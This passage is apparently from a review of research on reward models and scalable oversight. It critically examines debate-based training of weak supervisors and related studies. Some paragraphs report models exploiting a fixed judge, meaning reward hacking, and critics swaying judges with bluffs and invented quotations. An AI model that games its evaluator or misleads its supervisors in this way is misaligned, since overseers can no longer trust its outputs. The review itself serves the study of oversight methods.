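where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is low for text that the reward model, used as an ordinary language model, would be likely to write. If it would be much likelier to write the preferred answer, $M$ is large and training pushes the two scores further apart. If it would be likelier to write the rejected answer, $M$ is negative and the pair has less influence. This reduces the effect of mistaken labels, but also of correct labels that go against what the model already expects.

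Like RLP-SPG, ChARM also adds unlabelled pairs to the training data when its confidence in them exceeds a threshold. The paper's first version reported a 13% improvement over a conventional reward model in ranking preferences. The final version, *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports smaller gains of 4.85% on role-playing and 2.95% on general tasks.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to human judgement in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which studies generative reward models. These models write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Because there are only two options, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. When the models chose correctly, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were still flawed, meaning too different from a human critique. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may include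 valid points that the human didn't mention.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave extra reward for critiques whose main points matched a human's. Most of their data had no human critiques, so they trained another model, MetaRM, to predict this reward. Like the reward model in RLP, a fixed MetaRM became less accurate as the critiques changed during training. Updating it at every step kept its accuracy high.

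This repair has a firmer basis than RLP's because a human critique of two answers remains useful however the reward model's own critiques change. Wang and colleagues could therefore keep checking new critiques against old human ones, whereas an old preference between two answers can't be used to check a third. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 63.4% over seven test sets, compared with 61.6% without the reward for good critiques. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%.) When Wang and colleagues used the two reward models to train policies, judges preferred the policy from the critique-based one by 52% to 39%, with the rest ties. Its answers were also shorter, so a bias towards longer answers does not explain the result.

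Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, dropped the assumption that one answer is best for everyone. Their reward model uses a person's past choices to write a description of that person and scoring criteria that can change with the situation. An 8-billion-parameter version predicted people's choices with 72.7% accuracy on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Averaging 16 sets of scores for the person with eight based on similar users raised accuracy to 75.9%. Scores from similar users alone reached only 66.9%, so they were a useful supplement to evidence about the person but a poor substitute for it.

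### New labels, AI feedback or the policy's own answers

Other research supports retraining the reward model during RLHF but does not establish where the new information should come from. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated retraining with updated feedback in AlpacaFarm. Over-optimization tended to decrease with each round, although the gains became smaller. Restarting from the original policy each time, as RLP does in its single extra round, was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies initialized in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

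*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) is closer to RLP-UML. Its method, DIAL, keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers throughout PPO training, without requiring new preferences. The policy trained faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on a separate evaluation set. This supports the idea that unlabelled answers can help a reward model stay accurate as the policy changes, and suggests that continual updates may be better than RLP's single update.

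The case for new human labels is still strongest where a model's answers share an error, because the labels can contradict all ten answers. AI feedback can do the same if the judge is better than the policy, which may be why GPT-3.5's feedback helped Vicuna-7B while LLaMA-7B's judgements of its own answers did not help. Retraining on the policy's own answers is cheaper and probably most useful between rounds of labelling. All these options become less reliable when nobody can judge the answers well, a problem that Lang and colleagues try to address with debate.

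## Using debate to improve weak supervision

In January 2025, Lang and colleagues proposed that if people can supervise future models only weakly, a strong model could help build its own supervisor, even before anyone can trust it. Because the strong model might mislead that supervisor, they use debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed as a safety method in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and each can point out the other's false claims. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a supervisor who could not answer a question alone may still learn something reliable from the exchange.

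Most earlier studies tested whether reading a debate helps a judge pick the right answer. Lang and colleagues instead use debates to train a weak supervisor, whose labels then train the strong model. This step follows the weak-to-strong setup of Burns and colleagues.

### How debates become training labels

Each item in the experiment is a question with a proposed answer, and the task is to say whether the answer is correct. The method has four steps:

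1. Two copies of Qwen-14B take opposite sides at random and argue for three turns. The first makes its case, the second argues the opposite and lists flaws in that case, and the first replies.
2. Four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B learn to classify the answers, using the transcripts and the true labels. Each copy reads a different debate about the same question.
3. The four supervisors read debates about new questions and estimate the probability that each answer is correct. The average of their estimates becomes the weak label.
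4. Another copy of Qwen-14B, the student, trains on these labels.

These supervisors differ from an ordinary debate judge because they learn from the true labels in step 2. They can learn which patterns in a transcript tend to accompany correct answers, so they don't have to find the better argument persuasive. To do the same, people would need to practise on debates about questions with known answers, and what they learned would have to carry over to questions they cannot check.

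The paper's example gives only weak support to the idea that lies are easy to refute. The question is what people use to lift scrap iron, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. The second debater falsely claims that an electromagnet's field is too weak to lift heavy objects. The first debater replies that this argument is flawed and that electromagnets do lift magnetic materials. This reply offers no evidence and mostly repeats the original position, though Lang and colleagues call it convincing. A reader who knew nothing about electromagnets would have little basis for choosing a side.

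### Results on four datasets

The researchers used science questions (SciQ), two sets of reading questions (BoolQ and CosmosQA) and a set of human preferences between assistant replies (AnthropicHH). They compared their method with plain fine-tuning, in which the student learns from one Qwen-7B supervisor that never saw a debate. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the performance gap recovered (PGR) in brackets.

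| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Plain fine-tuning | With debate | Strong ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 (44.1) | 92.6 (76.5) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 (51.3) | 88.7 (69.2) | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 (30.4) | 88.8 (56.5) | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 (35.0) | 50.2 (70.0) | 50.8 |

For SciQ, the calculation is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{92.6 - 90.0}{93.4 - 90.0} = \frac{2.6}{3.4} \approx 76.5\%$$

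The method also beat two variants of fine-tuning that give weight to the student's own predictions.

The PGR figures make the improvement look larger than it is. Debate raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points over plain fine-tuning, but PGR measures gains relative to the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which is only 2.0 to 3.9 points. On AnthropicHH, a change of 0.1 points in accuracy moves PGR by 5 points. Lang and colleagues give no error bars. On 1,000 test questions, an accuracy near 92% would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is most of the SciQ gain. Testing every student on the same questions makes the comparison more precise than this suggests, but chance differences between training runs add uncertainty.

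The AnthropicHH result is best ignored because even the model trained on true labels scored only 50.8%, and guessing should score about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task. That left the student almost nothing to recover. This is unfortunate because AnthropicHH is the only one of the four datasets about what people want from an assistant. The evidence for debate therefore comes from three sets of questions with factual answers, and the gains are small but appear in all three.

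### What caused the improvement?

Lang and colleagues also trained students with fewer supervisors or fewer debates. The next table shows how many points of accuracy each version gained over plain fine-tuning.

| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One supervisor, one debate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Four supervisors, same debate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
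| Four supervisors, four debates | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A single debate with one supervisor raised performance gap recovered (PGR) on SciQ only slightly, from 44.1% with plain fine-tuning to 50.0%. About two thirds of the total gain appeared only when the four supervisors read different debates. The researchers conclude that the variety of arguments matters, which is plausible because four separate debates are less likely to share the same bad argument.

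But variety could help even without debate. Each transcript also contains some of Qwen-14B's information about the question, so four transcripts give the supervisors four samples of it. A useful test would give each supervisor a different explanation from Qwen-14B, with no opposing argument. The paper does not report this test, or results for any other ensemble that it identifies as trained without debate.

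Its comparisons with two other oversight methods only partly fill the gap. In consultancy, one copy of the strong model argues for an answer chosen at random, so it defends the wrong answer half the time. In market-making, which Hubinger proposed in 2020, one copy argues for whichever answer the weak supervisor did not choose. On SciQ, PGR was 44.1% with consultancy and 47.1% with market-making. On BoolQ, it was 46.2% with consultancy and 41.0% with market-making, both worse than plain fine-tuning.

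Debate with four supervisors clearly beat both alternatives. However, the alternatives ran for one turn instead of three, and Lang and colleagues do not say whether those methods also used four supervisors. If each used only one, the fair comparison is with the single-debate version, whose lead on SciQ was only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Lang and colleagues also call consultancy a relatively weak baseline.

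The paper also omits the accuracy of the debate-trained supervisors. PGR is always measured from the ordinary supervisor's score, so it combines the effect of better labels with any improvement of the student over the supervisors that labelled its data. On SciQ, the student only matched the four supervisors if they together scored 92.6%, but did much better than them if they scored 91%. The experiment therefore suggests that debates and ensembles produce better students, but cannot show that debate improves generalization from a given level of supervision.

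Accuracy on SciQ and AnthropicHH fell when debates went beyond three turns, which the researchers attribute to Qwen-14B's trouble with long transcripts. Four supervisors did noticeably better than three, while five or six did about as well as four. The gains from averaging usually shrink smoothly as supervisors are added, so some of the jump from three to four may be chance.

### Cost and the gap between models

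The method generates twelve arguments for each question, from four debates of three turns each, and trains four supervisors. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation. They also acknowledge that using a 7-billion-parameter model to supervise a 14-billion-parameter one is a modest test, and that future models may differ from their supervisors in reasoning and planning as well as size.

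Their November 2025 paper on selective supervision suggests that the size of the gap between supervisor and student matters a great deal. It used the same student, Qwen-14B, with weaker supervisors. On BoolQ, plain fine-tuning had recovered 51% of the performance gap with Qwen-7B as supervisor, but in this paper it recovered only 18% with Qwen-1.8B and almost nothing with GPT-2. On SciQ, the figure stayed near 45% throughout. The debate experiment excluded GPT-2 models as too limited to work closely with a strong model, so it did not test the cases in which a supervisor most needs help.

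The selective method uses weak labels only where the strong model doubts that it knows the answer. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, it raised PGR to 71% on SciQ, 41% on BoolQ and 45% on CosmosQA. But the strong model's ability to judge which questions it could answer did not carry over to every harder task. After learning to make this judgment on science questions from ARC, Qwen-14B separated the SciQ questions it could answer from those it couldn't with a score of 89%, where 50% is chance. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, it scored 48%. Debate has the advantage of not needing this ability, but Lang and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

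Both methods assume that the student gained abilities in pre-training that weak labels can draw out. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on hundreds of intermediate versions of the Pythia and OLMo models. Students began to outperform their supervisors only after enough pre-training. In a simplified mathematical model, they also show that a student improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias. This is a good reason to improve the supervisor, as the debate paper tries to do, and not just how the student learns from it.

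### Earlier combinations of the two approaches

In February 2024, Sang, Wang and colleagues combined scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization on SciQ, with some success, in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. Lang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe their debate paper as the first demonstration that this combination improves results on these benchmarks. They do not cite the earlier work.

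Sang and colleagues used Qwen-1.8B-chat as the supervisor and Qwen-7B as both helper and student. When the helper supplied background knowledge about each question, the supervisor's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9% and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%. Combining eleven runs raised these figures to 76.8% and 85.1%. In total, a gain of 9.2 points for the supervisor led to a gain of 2.5 points for the student. Because the two gains can differ this much, the lack of supervisor accuracies in the later paper matters.

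Debate, however, did not help. After three rounds, the supervisor scored 66.7% and the student 82.2%, both slightly lower than without debate. In one case, the supervisor correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the subject of organic chemistry when asked directly, then accepted it after reading a debate. Sang and colleagues blame the long, complicated context and suggest that debate may be less suited to questions with objective answers.

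The later success on the same dataset counts against that second explanation. The supervisor in the 2024 experiment was much smaller than the ones Lang and colleagues used. It also had no training on the task or on debates, whereas they trained theirs on transcripts with true labels. Either difference could explain why their supervisors did better.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, September 2024) described another way to combine debate with weak supervision. In its framework, a judge compares the strong model's explanation with the weak model's, and the score helps train the strong model. The 2025 paper therefore seems to be new only in training weak supervisors on debates between strong models and getting better students as a result, which is narrower than its claim.

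### When debate helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a weak judge, using five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Unlike the Qwen-7B supervisors, these judges did not learn from true labels. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

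Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges checked solutions much less often after a critic had responded. This implies that the judge needs a minimum level of competence, though Elasky and colleagues found that a judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict the result. With only five pairs, these conditions are only a reasonable hypothesis.

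*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without debate, the model learned to exploit the judge, and the model's accuracy fell after an early peak. Training a critic alongside the model prevented this decline and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on verified answers.

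The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge benefited from an extra round in which the first model answered the critic, but the normal judge did not.

These findings are compatible. Handicapping the judge widens the gap between judge and critic, which is the first of the two conditions for debate to help. The extra round may have restored the second condition. When the handicapped judge saw only the solution and the critique, the critic easily swayed it with bluffs and invented quotations, but after a rebuttal the judge seemed to return to the mathematical details. A weaker judge may therefore gain more from debate as long as it can still follow and check the arguments. Neither study varied the judge's ability widely enough to find where that stops being true.

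Training also helps explain why the studies found different effects from extra rounds. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their debaters had not been trained to win over the judge, so there may have been fewer deceptive arguments to answer. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, selected the answers that scored best with a judge and found that extra rounds helped where this selection had started to exploit the judge's mistakes. The Qwen-14B debaters in the 2025 paper were not trained to win over the judge either. The finding that three turns are enough may therefore not hold for models that have learned to persuade, and the method has not yet been tested against a debater skilled at misleading its supervisor.

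Debate's adversarial format may be a handicap when the debaters are honest. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two models look for the source of their disagreement and revise their positions instead of defending them. On expert-level questions, weaker judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. The debate paper is concerned with untrusted models, and assuming this about them would remove much of the problem.

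All these experiments use a small model in place of a human supervisor, and people may respond to debate differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

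Weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy further, to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges improved their accuracy significantly. This fits the small benefit Lang and colleagues found when their four supervisors all read the same debate. It also suggests that experiments with small models may understate how much debate can help people, although 57.6% is still low for a choice between two statements.
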